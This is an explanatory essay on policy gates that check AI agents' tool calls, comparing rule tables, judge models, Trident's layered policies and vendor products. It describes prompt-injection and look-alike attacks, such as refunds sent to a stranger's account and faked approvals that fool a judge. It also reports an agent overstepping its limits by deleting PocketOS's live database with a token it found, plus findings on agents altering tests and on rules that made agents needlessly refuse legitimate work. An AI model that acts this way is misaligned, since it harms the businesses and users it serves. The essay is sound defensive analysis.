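A customer asks for 75 dollars back on day 40. The gate has every fact it needs but no rule to apply, because the request falls in the gap that a completeness check finds in the table.

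Suppose the shop gives its agent a terminal, and the agent types a command that runs a script. The script might print a sales report or pay a refund. The connector cannot turn the command into an amount and a number of days, so the gate cannot use the table. Any new tool causes the same problem until somebody writes connector code for it.

In a third case, the agent calls issue_refund for 80 dollars on day 10, but the call names a bank account that doesn't belong to the customer. The table has no column for the payee, so the connector supplies two ordinary facts, R1 matches, and the gate approves a payment to a stranger. This request is a look-alike. Its facts match those of a legitimate request, but it means something different. The recalled heater and MYCIN's patient with cholera are also look-alikes, though in the heater case the gate wrongly refuses the refund.

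| Request | Default deny | Default allow | Ask a person when no rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 dollars on day 40 | refuses | pays | a person sees the amount and the day, and decides |
| A command that runs a script | refuses, even if the script is harmless | runs it, even if the script is harmful | a person has to read the script |
| 80 dollars on day 10, to a stranger's account | pays | pays | pays, and nobody looks |

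The gate uses its default only when no rule matches, so the outcome for the stranger's account is the same whatever the default is. A stricter default therefore does not change how the gate handles look-alikes.

### What default deny costs

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a gate that denies by default and fails closed. They tested it with five Qwen models on two benchmarks, and the results differed greatly.

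For the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, the team had written policies that covered all of the agent's tools. Task success was 72.7 per cent without the gate and 70.9 per cent with it when its refusals included an explanation. The difference could be due to chance.

The other benchmark, DTap, includes attacks on agents in areas such as finance, travel and telecom. The gate required an exact permission for every effect of a call, and the team gave the agents permission only to read public data and the customer's own records. In 1,419 of 1,862 harmless episodes (76 per cent), an agent without the gate made a call that the gate would have stopped. In 1,061 of these, the first such call lacked authority. Agents also made calls that the gate would have stopped in 73 per cent of episodes with an attack, so a refusal hardly helped to tell an attack from a harmless episode.

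With the gate on, success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. Part of this fall came from the medical tasks, where the gate blocked agents from registering patients and most later steps then failed. Excluding those tasks, success fell from 60.2 to 24.3 per cent. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely need to change a record, success on them stayed at 75 per cent, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent.

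These figures mainly reflect the permissions the researchers chose. A company that wants its agent to book flights will permit it to do so, and the gate will then stop fewer harmless tasks and probably fewer attacks. Sankar and colleagues warn that their setup overstates the protection. The experiment does show what happens under default deny when nobody has anticipated the work. In travel, finance and legal research, agents with the gate completed no harmless tasks.

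On DTap, the gate also stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine what they would do. Almost half of these were general shell commands, and another 835 were orders to trade shares at the market price, which don't include a price. On τ²-bench, where each tool does one specific thing, the gate stopped no calls for this reason. A company can therefore avoid much of the problem by giving its agent narrow tools, such as issue_refund, instead of a terminal. If the agent needs a terminal, the gate can evaluate each command by its observed effects, as Tether does.

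### More rules for unfamiliar commands

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tests how well rules handle harmless and harmful actions that look alike. An agent might use the same program to send usage statistics to its company's monitoring service or stolen passwords to an attacker. A command that reads a stored password looks the same whether the agent is repairing a server or stealing the password.

AgentTrust started with 170 rules, which mostly look for dangerous patterns in the text of an action. Each action gets one of four verdicts (allow, warn, hold for review or block), and only an exact match with the right answer counts as correct. The rules scored 95.4 per cent on 630 actions of familiar kinds, but only 48.1 per cent on 189 realistic new ones. Yang then wrote more rules, using a separate set of development cases as a guide, and tested them on the same 189 actions:

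| Subject of the action | Original rules | With extra rules | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts and secrets | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Outgoing network traffic | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Build and deployment systems | 36% | 48% | 96% |
| Files and configuration | 50% | 58% | 79% |
| Shell commands | 73% | 77% | 82% |
| Databases | 29% | 29% | 86% |
| Software packages | 50% | 50% | 80% |
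| Monitoring | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| All | 48% | 56% | 85% |

Two other judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, reached about 84 per cent, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 76. Each of these four judges flagged at most 7 per cent of the harmless actions, compared with 22 per cent for the rules.

Yang concludes that rules cannot separate cases where the verdict depends on intent, however many rules somebody writes. The extra rules did not improve results for databases, software packages or monitoring, but they did for network traffic and build systems, which Yang also classes as depending on intent. They also reduced the share of dangerous actions that the gate missed from 52.9 to 33.3 per cent. The test had only about two dozen actions per category, so it could easily have missed a small improvement. The failure of one person's extra rules to help in three categories does not show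 that no rules could.

### Missing facts

Yang also argues on logical grounds that if a harmless command and a harmful one consist of the same characters, no function of those characters can allow one and block the other. This is correct, but it applies equally to a judge model that sees only the command. A stronger model would not help, because the command does not contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

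The judges probably did better because most look-alikes differ in some detail. In several of Yang's examples, the two versions differ in where the data goes or how much of it the agent takes. A judge can find these differences in the text and work out what they mean. A rule could also use them if the connector supplied them as facts.

The banking rules in *NOMOS*, for example, allow payments only to people the user has named or paid before. They can therefore treat two payments of the same amount differently, depending on whether the account number came from the user or from a document the agent read. *NOMOS* reports that seven of the nine attack goals in AgentDojo's banking tests depend only on whether the user named the target. This is why three rules were enough to cover the attempts to pay the attacker in all nine.

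The shop could do something similar by adding a column for whether the refund goes back to the payment method used for the order. The retail policy in τ²-bench restricts where refunds may go, and LEANGUARD refused 65 returns in those tests. Sankar and colleagues later ran a program that searches for a small change that would make a refused call acceptable. For 64 of the 65 returns, it proved that sending the refund to the original payment method would satisfy the policy.

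Adding a new fact reduces the number of different cases that look identical in the data but doesn't eliminate them, and the rule on payees still produced both false positives and false negatives. Someone also has to realise that the payee matters before adding a column for it.

### Broad prohibitions and clear-cut tests

Rule authors who cannot list every dangerous case may write a broader prohibition, but this can make the agent less useful. The broader Slack rule in *NOMOS* stopped every attack but cut success on harmless tasks from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent.

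In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm on a moving base and submitted 1,000 proposed actions to a gate. The gate allowed all 493 authorised actions and stopped 490 of the 507 unauthorised ones. The 17 it missed were violations that depended on context, such as using a skill outside its permitted environment.

However, every skill in the simulation came with a declaration of the permissions it needed, how risky it was and where the robot could use it. Qin and colleagues credit the absence of false refusals to this "well-separated policy boundary", and they expect some false refusals in real use. The simulation contained no legitimate actions that resembled forbidden ones, so it could not measure how often a gate would refuse them. The simulation is good evidence that a gate applies clear rules correctly, but it provides little evidence about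 how a gate handles unforeseen cases.

### Rules first and a judge model for the rest

Rules take little compute and are predictable, while judge models handle unfamiliar cases better, so it makes sense to use both. On the 630 familiar actions, Yang let a judge model make the rules' verdict stricter when the model was confident enough, but never more lenient. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, accuracy rose from 95.4 to 98.3 per cent. The share of dangerous actions that the system missed fell from 6.1 to 0.9 per cent, with no increase in false alarms.

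On the 189 unfamiliar actions, the same arrangement scored about 78 per cent, while the judge alone scored about 85. The rules wrongly stopped many harmless actions, and the judge could not release them. Yang proposes letting the judge lead when the actions are unfamiliar. But Yang knew in advance which test set was unfamiliar, whereas a deployed gate would have to detect unfamiliar actions. This would be hardest for look-alikes, which by definition look familiar.

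If the shop's gate sends the judge only the calls that no rule matches, the judge will review the 75-dollar refund and the script but not the stranger's account, because R1 has already allowed that payment. To catch look-alikes, the judge must also review calls that the rules allow, which takes more time and money.

A judge can also be wrong because it lacks facts that the rules have. Sankar and colleagues asked a judge model to review the calls that LEANGUARD had allowed on τ²-bench, and it objected to 182 of them:

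| Reason for the objection | Calls |
|---|---|
| Whether the customer had agreed to an action that requires confirmation | 71 |
| A rule relied on records that the judge had not seen | 37 |
| No rule covered the matter, such as a transfer to human staff | 69 |
| The call only read data | 5 |

The 69 objections on matters without a rule help the owner find gaps in the policy. But some of the other objections were mistakes. For example, the judge objected when the agent turned on roaming for phone lines that were abroad according to the records. A judge at the gate should therefore get the facts that the rules use, as well as the text of the conversation.

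Yang also tried to make the judge learn from earlier decisions. Reusing the verdict on the most similar past action gave the right answer only about 58 per cent of the time, because that action often had the opposite verdict. Showing the judge similar cases and letting it decide worked better. On 98 difficult actions, this raised accuracy from 70 to 84 per cent when two judge models had agreed on each stored case. Accuracy was only 72 per cent when the stored verdicts came from one judge and were unchecked, which suggests that precedents need checking just as rules do.

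### Written rules that a model applies

A company can also keep its rules in plain language and have a model decide whether each one applies. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested this with two general models and 22 decision models. Decision models answer a list of questions with probabilities and don't write text. One of the rules covers actions that permanently delete data. Ordinary code then combines the model's answers and decides whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user.

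This design could help with requests that a connector cannot express. The model takes the shell command as input, so nobody has to translate it into typed facts first. The rule also doesn't have to list every command that deletes data, because the model can already recognize many of them.

One-sentence rules were not precise enough. The eight leading models detected 85 to 90 per cent of the hazards, but they also interrupted between 12 and 32 per cent of harmless actions. Small error rates add up when a gate checks many rules. If each of 23 rules wrongly fired on 1 per cent of harmless actions, independently of the others, the share of harmless actions interrupted would be:

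1 − (1 − 0.01)²³ ≈ 21%

Beno then added examples and counterexamples to each rule. With the model Jev 1.14, the share of hazards detected rose from 89.3 to 98.2 per cent, and the share of harmless actions interrupted fell from 30.6 to 4.8 per cent. When Beno replaced the names of commands and tools in the examples with general descriptions, the ten strongest models detected almost the same share of hazards, so the improvement did not depend on recognising particular commands.

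After the first experiments, Beno had the test's models write 16 new scenarios, and the approach worked on these too. Detection improved for 22 of the 23 models tested. For Jev 1.14, it rose from 84.6 to 95.6 per cent, and the number of harmless actions interrupted fell from 15 to 4 out of 60. This is the best evidence so far that clear written rules can extend to cases their authors did not list.

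These results call for caution because language models wrote and labelled all the cases. The models that wrote the examples had seen the detailed rulebook used for labelling, so the examples may have worked partly by conveying the labellers' own boundaries. Beno also works for Agent Approve, which is bringing out a policy engine of this kind.

The test also left out the hardest look-alikes. If the call alone did not show whether a rule applied, Beno marked the answer as unknown and did not score it. In the refund example, a model that sees an account number but not the customer's records would have to guess whether the account is the right one. The models can also miss a hazard when the system shortens a long action to fit. Most models lost between 9 and 39 points of detection when Beno cut actions off after 16 kilobytes, although this test used only 20 actions.

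### Amending the rules under a fixed limit

For some requests, no one can write complete rules in advance. In an example from *Trident* (2026), a manager forwards a caterer's email, and the user asks the agent to handle any requests in it and to pay from the team's account. The agent learns whom to pay, and for what, only by reading the email, which an attacker may have altered.

Trident deals with this through three layers of policy:

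- An administrator writes the root policy, which applies to every task. It might allow payments of up to 5,000 dollars to vendors already on file. Neither the agent nor the user can change it.
- A language model writes a narrower ceiling for the task. It uses the user's request and other trusted information, and never sees the email.
- The task policy states what the agent may do at the moment. It can gain permissions as the agent learns more, within limits set beforehand.

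The task policy might permit one payment to an account that appears in the company's vendor records. When the agent looks up the caterer, the gate fills in the account number from those records, so a false number in the email has no effect. No trusted record contains the amount, so the policy can only cap it. An attacker who changed a bill from $1,200 to $4,900 could still get the payment through, unless the user's request had set a limit below that.

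If the agent needs something else, the user can approve a single call or ask for an amendment and confirm it. Either may exceed the ceiling for the task, but not the root policy. In the shop, a member of staff could approve the 75-dollar refund on day 40, or even the recalled heater, but nobody could use the agent to pay an account unconnected with the order if the root policy forbade it.

The system also limits how much an attacker's text can influence the agent's plan. The model that plans never reads untrusted text. It can ask another model questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and the gate counts the bits of information that come back. With an allowance of β bits for answers and σ bits for signals such as refused calls, the attacker can choose among at most this many courses of action:

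2^(β+σ)

If the total is ten bits, that makes 1,024. One of them could still be harmful, so the rules remain necessary.

On a new benchmark of 45 tasks that depend on untrusted data, Trident completed between 54 and 74 per cent of the tasks under attack, depending on the model. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the requests for approval. But *Trident* accepts that there is no complete solution for a request such as "Do what Jane's email says". Because the user has left everything to the email, no policy can always distinguish what the user wanted from what an attacker added. The person who approves the call then has to work out which it is, and too many approval requests would encourage people to approve without looking.

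### Rules learned from past failures

Organisations can also use their agents' mistakes to find cases they overlooked. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) turned 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 rules. Each rule sets out when it applies, what not to do, any exceptions and what to do instead. Under one rule, the agent must repair the program rather than change a failing test to make it pass, unless the task is to correct the test.

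They then tried the rules on 100 other tasks, each with a trap such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, did each task three times with the rules and three times without:

| Outcome | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did something it should not have | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Completed all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Needlessly refused or skipped legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
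| Handled the trap, did all legitimate work and did nothing wrong | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules clearly helped on tasks that had not been used to create them, although they made the agent too cautious. But the new tasks came from the same collection as the old ones and contained similar traps, so the results may not extend to kinds of failure that nobody has recorded.

AgentGuard adds the relevant rules to the model's instructions but does not intercept actions, so it is also not a gate. In 33 of the 100 tasks, the agent misbehaved at least once both with and without the rules. Dai and Wang's method could still help the owner of a gate, because recorded failures show which columns and rows are missing. Somebody would have to check the new rules first, since a rule written after one bad refund could easily block many legitimate ones.

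### Trained judgment instead of rules

Anthropic argues more generally for judgment in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Rules often fail to cover unforeseen situations, and following them rigidly can lead to bad results where they no longer serve their purpose. Good judgment can adapt to new situations and weigh considerations that no rule mentions. Anthropic therefore generally prefers to train its models in values and judgment, and to explain the rules it does impose.

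It also raises a concern about what a model learns from a rigid rule. Suppose a model must always recommend professional help when someone talks about their feelings, even when this does not help the person. The model might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and apply that lesson in other situations. This concern is about training, so it does not apply to a gate outside the model, which does not change the model's values.

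The argument about unforeseen situations does apply to a gate. An agent with good judgment would see that a shop should take back a heater that might catch fire, even on day 75, but R3 has no condition for fire risk. An agent might also notice that a refund was going to a stranger, even though no column covers the payee.

The usual answer is that judgment is harder to inspect. The refund manager can read R3 and know that the gate will refuse every refund after day 60 that reaches it with correct facts, unless another row conflicts. She can prove what a change to the table will do, and she can rerun January's rules on January's facts in March. With a judge model, she can test a sample of cases and read the reasons it gives, but those reasons may not be what produced the decision. She also may not get the same decision twice. When Beno sent identical requests to two of the decision models two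 weeks apart, the share of hazards they detected changed by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. It sets a few absolute limits for Claude and favours firm rules where mistakes could cause severe harm, where judgment may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would encourage manipulation. Refunds seem to meet at least the last condition, since a customer can gain money by persuading the agent. The argument for judgment is stronger for tasks such as answering a complaint, where nobody could write a useful table and a mistake is easier to correct.

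The shop can benefit from the agent's judgment without letting it override the table. If the agent notices that the heater is on a recall list, it could ask for an exception, and the gate could hold the refund for a member of staff instead of refusing it. The agent still could not pay the money itself, however persuasive the customer was. The request would also appear in the log, where the refund manager could see that her table needs a column for recalls. This would not help with the stranger's account if an attacker had fooled the agent, because the agent would have no reason to ask. For that case, the shop needs either a rule about the payee or a separate check on the payments that its rules allow.

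## Rule layers in agent products now on offer

Companies no longer have to build a gate themselves. AWS opened Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore to all its customers in March 2026, and Microsoft announced its Agent Control Specification in June. Google has a product, still in preview in late November, in which a judge model applies rules written in plain language (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*).

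These gates work at different points. AWS's gateway checks a call on its way from the agent to the tool. According to Google Cloud, its gateway intercepts the model's reply before the agent receives it, and replaces a refused tool call with a denial message. Microsoft's specification comes with software that developers build into the agent's own program. Microsoft lists eight points where that program can check the rules: when the agent starts, when input arrives, before and after each call to the model, before and after each tool call, before the final answer, and when the agent shuts down. To stop a refund, the check must run before the tool call, though a check afterward can still keep a card number from reaching the model.

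IBM's rule system, ODM, belongs in the comparison because agents can reach its decision services through the Model Context Protocol.

| | AWS | Microsoft | Google | IBM's ODM as a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the rules | Cedar, or English that a model translates into Cedar | Rego, Cedar or another | English | Decision tables and other formats |
| Facts available | The call's arguments, the user's identity token, the time | Whatever the agent's program supplies | The conversation, the tools, the proposed call | Whatever the agent sends |
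| No rule matches | Refuse | The rule author decides | Allow if the call fits the user's request | The agent decides what to do |
| Trial without enforcement | One rule or all of them | A rule can warn instead of refusing | All rules together | Simulation on recorded cases |
| Can it stop a call? | Yes | Yes, if the program obeys the verdict | Yes | No |

### Who writes the rules

AWS expects security, compliance and operations staff to write the rules, in Cedar or in English. If they use English, a language model drafts the Cedar. The service then generates a schema from the tool descriptions, checks the draft against it, and runs Cedar Analysis to find logical errors. AWS gives the example of a permit that requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member, where the author meant "or". When somebody attaches rules to a gateway, the service analyses the whole set and by default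 rejects the set if it finds a fault.

These checks would not detect a draft that counted the shop's 30 days from the order instead of the delivery. AWS reports that they make the drafts significantly more accurate but gives no figure, and in Zhou and colleagues' tests, leading models wrote valid Cedar that was usually wrong. Somebody therefore has to read the drafts. AWS considers Cedar clear enough for auditors without a technical background. That seems optimistic for a language with expressions like `principal.hasTag("customer_tier")`, but the refund manager could probably learn it much faster than Java.

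Google's rules are English sentences, up to 5,000 characters per policy, and the judge applies them as written. Google Cloud advises against rules such as "Don't give money back to angry shoppers outside of regular business hours", because "angry" is subjective, the hours lack a time zone, and "money back" doesn't match the refund tool's parameter name, refund_amount. It recommends rules such as a limit of 50 dollars on account credits, with no credit for a shipping delay if the order is less than five days old.

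The recommended rule is very similar to a row in a decision table. A table would apply it the same way every time, and a program could check the table for gaps, so a judge model adds little to a rule this precise. A judge model is more useful for rules that depend on the meaning of a message, which a table column cannot represent.

Microsoft lets the owner choose the language. Its examples use Rego, which programmers use for access rules. A security team can keep the rules in one place, but the agent's developers still have to decide where to check them and which facts to supply.

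### What each gate knows about a call

AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* describes a refund tool whose only argument is the amount. A rule permits refunds below 1,000 dollars, so a test call for 500 dollars is allowed and one for 2,000 is blocked. The rule can't distinguish between orders because it receives only the amount. A real installation would add the order number and take the user's identity from a signed token. Limiting the daily total is harder because Cedar, by design, keeps no record of earlier calls, so another program would have to track the total and supply it.

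Microsoft's rule checker has no memory either, but the agent's program sends it a full description of the situation each time. This can include earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of the data the agent has read, any approvals, and verdicts from classifiers and judge models. A rule on the daily refund total is therefore possible, but only if the developers include the earlier refunds in the description.

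Google's judge works mainly from the conversation, which is risky, as one of Google's own examples shows. A rule forbids starting a marketing campaign without explicit approval from a manager. The user writes that a named vice-president has reviewed the plan and approved a budget of 50,000 dollars. The judge allows the call because the conversation now documents the approval, although nobody has asked the vice-president. If the shop had a similar rule for refunds over 100 dollars, a customer might get around it by writing that a supervisor had already agreed.

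AWS's gate has also become less purely rule-based. AWS announced on 17 June 2026 that its rules could use automated checks for planted instructions and leaks of sensitive information, according to Ishikawa (2026), in *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A Cedar rule can now refuse a call if, for example, a classifier is more than 70 per cent confident that a message contains violence. Anyone can read that rule, but they can't tell from it why the classifier scored a particular message above the threshold.

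### Calls that no rule covers

AWS refuses such calls. If the rules would always block a tool, AWS also removes it from the agent's list of tools, so the agent doesn't waste steps trying to use it. A newly added tool stays unavailable until somebody writes a rule that permits it.

In Microsoft's design, an error leads to a refusal, but the rule file determines what happens when no rule matches. Microsoft's example for an email tool defaults to "allow". baeke.info (2026) describes a sample agent with the same default and rules that refuse four file-changing tools by name. It suggests default deny for real use, because a software update might add a fifth such tool, which would be allowed if no rule mentioned it.

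Google's second check offers some protection against harm that nobody foresaw. The judge applies the written rules and also compares each call with the user's request, unless the owner switches that comparison off. If the user asks for a calendar summary and the model proposes to send an email, the judge should refuse even though no rule mentions email. In another Google example, which Pogorelec describes, a finance agent reads a planning document with a hidden instruction to empty a folder of drafts. The agent proposes the deletions, but the judge refuses because the user did not ask for them.

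This works best when the request is specific. In another Google example, Jordan tells an agent to read new emails each morning and "process what you can". Hidden instructions in an email to forward everything to a stranger are still easy to recognise as an attack. But if a supplier emails to ask for a copy of a contract, the judge has to guess whether Jordan would want it sent. *Trident* describes this problem as unsolvable in general.

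Google's engine also leaves some calls unevaluated. It does not check replies that the model streams (sends piece by piece as it writes them), or calls to a model whose web address is not on the owner's list. An owner who sees no refusals in the log should therefore first check that the engine is receiving the calls.

### Logs and trial runs

AWS logs the gate's decisions in CloudWatch, its monitoring service, and offers the most precise trial mode of the three. An owner can run one new rule on live calls while the existing rules stay in force, according to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*. The service counts how often the new rule would have changed the decision. If the refund manager adds a rule permitting refunds of up to 150 dollars in this mode, she can see from the count how many refunds her current rules block that the new one would allow.

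The count could mislead her if she wanted to lower the limit from 100 to 60 dollars. A new permit for refunds up to 60 dollars would change no decisions, because the old permit already covers them all. AWS describes a count that stays at zero as a sign that activating the rule won't block current traffic, which is true as long as the old permit stays. But to lower the limit, she would also have to remove the old permit, and refunds between 60 and 100 dollars would stop. To see that effect beforehand, she should test a rule that forbids refunds over 60 dollars.

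For rules that use a classifier's score, AWS recommends collecting scores for days or weeks, having people label a sample, and using the results to choose a threshold. In its example, the owner lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.65, and the rule keeps the same ID. An auditor who finds only that ID in an old log entry would need the edit history to know which threshold applied.

Google also has a dry-run mode, in which the judge records its verdicts but blocks nothing. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the owner sets this mode for the whole connection between the gateway and the judge. Using it to try one new rule would stop enforcement of all the others on that connection, so it would be safer to do the dry run on a test copy of the agent.

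Google's example log entry, for a refund, contains the tool's name, the verdict, the number of tokens used, and a sentence explaining that the call fits the user's request and the rules on order ID length. It leaves out the refund amount, the order number and the wording of the rules. Nobody could reproduce the decision from this entry, and even with all the facts the judge might decide differently. Pogorelec quotes a warning from Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer, that verdicts may vary. Sehrawat recommends a dry run before enforcement.

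Microsoft's default log also leaves out the tool's arguments. Microsoft's rules can return a warning instead of a refusal, so a rule author could introduce a new prohibition as a warning and read the log for a few weeks before enforcing it.

### Rule services that an agent may skip

IBM's ODM has better tools for inspecting rules than any of these gates. But when it is one of several tools an agent can call, its decisions are only advisory, because the agent can skip the call or ignore the result, even if the agent is prompted to consult ODM before every refund. Skipped calls also leave ODM's log incomplete, since it lists only the decisions the agent requested and has no entry for a refund paid without one.

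Putting ODM behind a gate would make its answers binding. Alternatively, ODM could return a signed approval for one order and one amount with its answer. The payment system could then reject any refund without a valid approval, so an agent that skipped ODM could not issue a refund.

Either arrangement would let the shop keep the decision tables and simulations that the agent platforms mostly lack. The shop would also need somebody to build and maintain the connection.

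Microsoft's software needs a similar check on how developers install it. According to Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the agent's program has to request each verdict and carry it out. If a developer forgets to add that request before a tool, the tool has no gate. Agentic AI's *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* adds that the wider toolkit runs inside the Python software around the agent and has no control below that level. The toolkit's documentation therefore recommends running agents in separate containers. Otherwise, an agent that can run its own code on the same machine might get around the gate or tamper with it.

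### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. It did so in a single nine-second call to Railway, which hosted the database, and the call also deleted the backups stored with it. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

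Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to a post on the aggregator Bubbles, it ran into a credential that did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of live storage, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours and that the data has since been restored.

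Several rules could have prevented the deletion:

| Rule | Fact it needs | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| An agent needs a person's approval to delete a volume | The kind of operation | The gate must recognise the call as a deletion |
| An agent working in staging may not change the live system | Which system the volume belongs to | The fact must come from Railway's records, since the agent may be wrong about it |
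| An agent may perform only the operations on a list | The kind of operation | The list also blocks harmless work that nobody put on it |
| A token for domains may change only domains | The token's purpose | Railway has to enforce it |

All but the last work only if the call passes through a gate. AWS's gateway checks only the tools behind it, and an agent that finds a working token can contact Railway directly. Google's judge might well have blocked the deletion, which went far beyond a routine task in staging, but only if Cursor's exchanges with its model went through Google's gateway without streaming. Microsoft's design would have required somebody to build the check into Cursor or the software around it. A narrower token would have worked whichever route the agent took, which is why Millstone and colleagues keep credentials behind the gate.

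The rule about tokens was easy to miss beforehand, because somebody reviewing the risks of a token for web domains would have had little reason to think about storage volumes. Writing a rule against deleting live data takes much less foresight, and somebody may have done so. Crane reports that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the specific safety rules it had violated. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but the list suggests that the agent's instructions included relevant rules and that nothing enforced them.

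A person's approval would have helped only if the request had stated that the volume held the live database and its backups. An approver who saw only the volume's ID and the words "fix staging credentials" might have agreed.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* notes that Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision. Crane was not a neutral judge, having a business to defend and complaints against both suppliers. But the broad token, the missing confirmation and the backups on the same volume are all matters of design, and any one of them could have turned a smaller mistake into a serious loss. The case proves that such a deletion can happen, but we can't tell from it how often agents do this or how many deletions a gate has already prevented, since refused calls rarely make the news.

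### Figures from live use

AWS's and Google's guides show what customers can buy and how to set it up, but they give no figures for how often the gates refuse calls in customers' systems, how many of those refusals are mistakes, or how often staff overrule them. The endorsements from IBM, KPMG and other companies on Microsoft's page for its specification contain no figures either.

In Microsoft's own published test, a defensive prompt reduced violations from 8 to 6 per cent, while a rule written in Rego reduced them to zero, even in subject areas that the team had not prepared for. The rule blocks access to records of customers marked as very wealthy, VIP or restricted. It worked in new areas because every service in the test marked its records in the same way, but few companies have records that consistent. Like the zeros in earlier experiments, the result mainly confirms that a gate applies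 its rule when the necessary fact is available.

Existing technology could produce better evidence. AWS's service already counts the decisions that a trial rule would change, and any gate with a log can count its refusals. A customer could have people review random samples of refused and allowed calls to estimate how many refusals were wrong and how many harmful calls got through. The second estimate would need a far larger sample because harmful calls are rare. An independent group would then have to collect these results from many companies, including those whose gates had worked badly.
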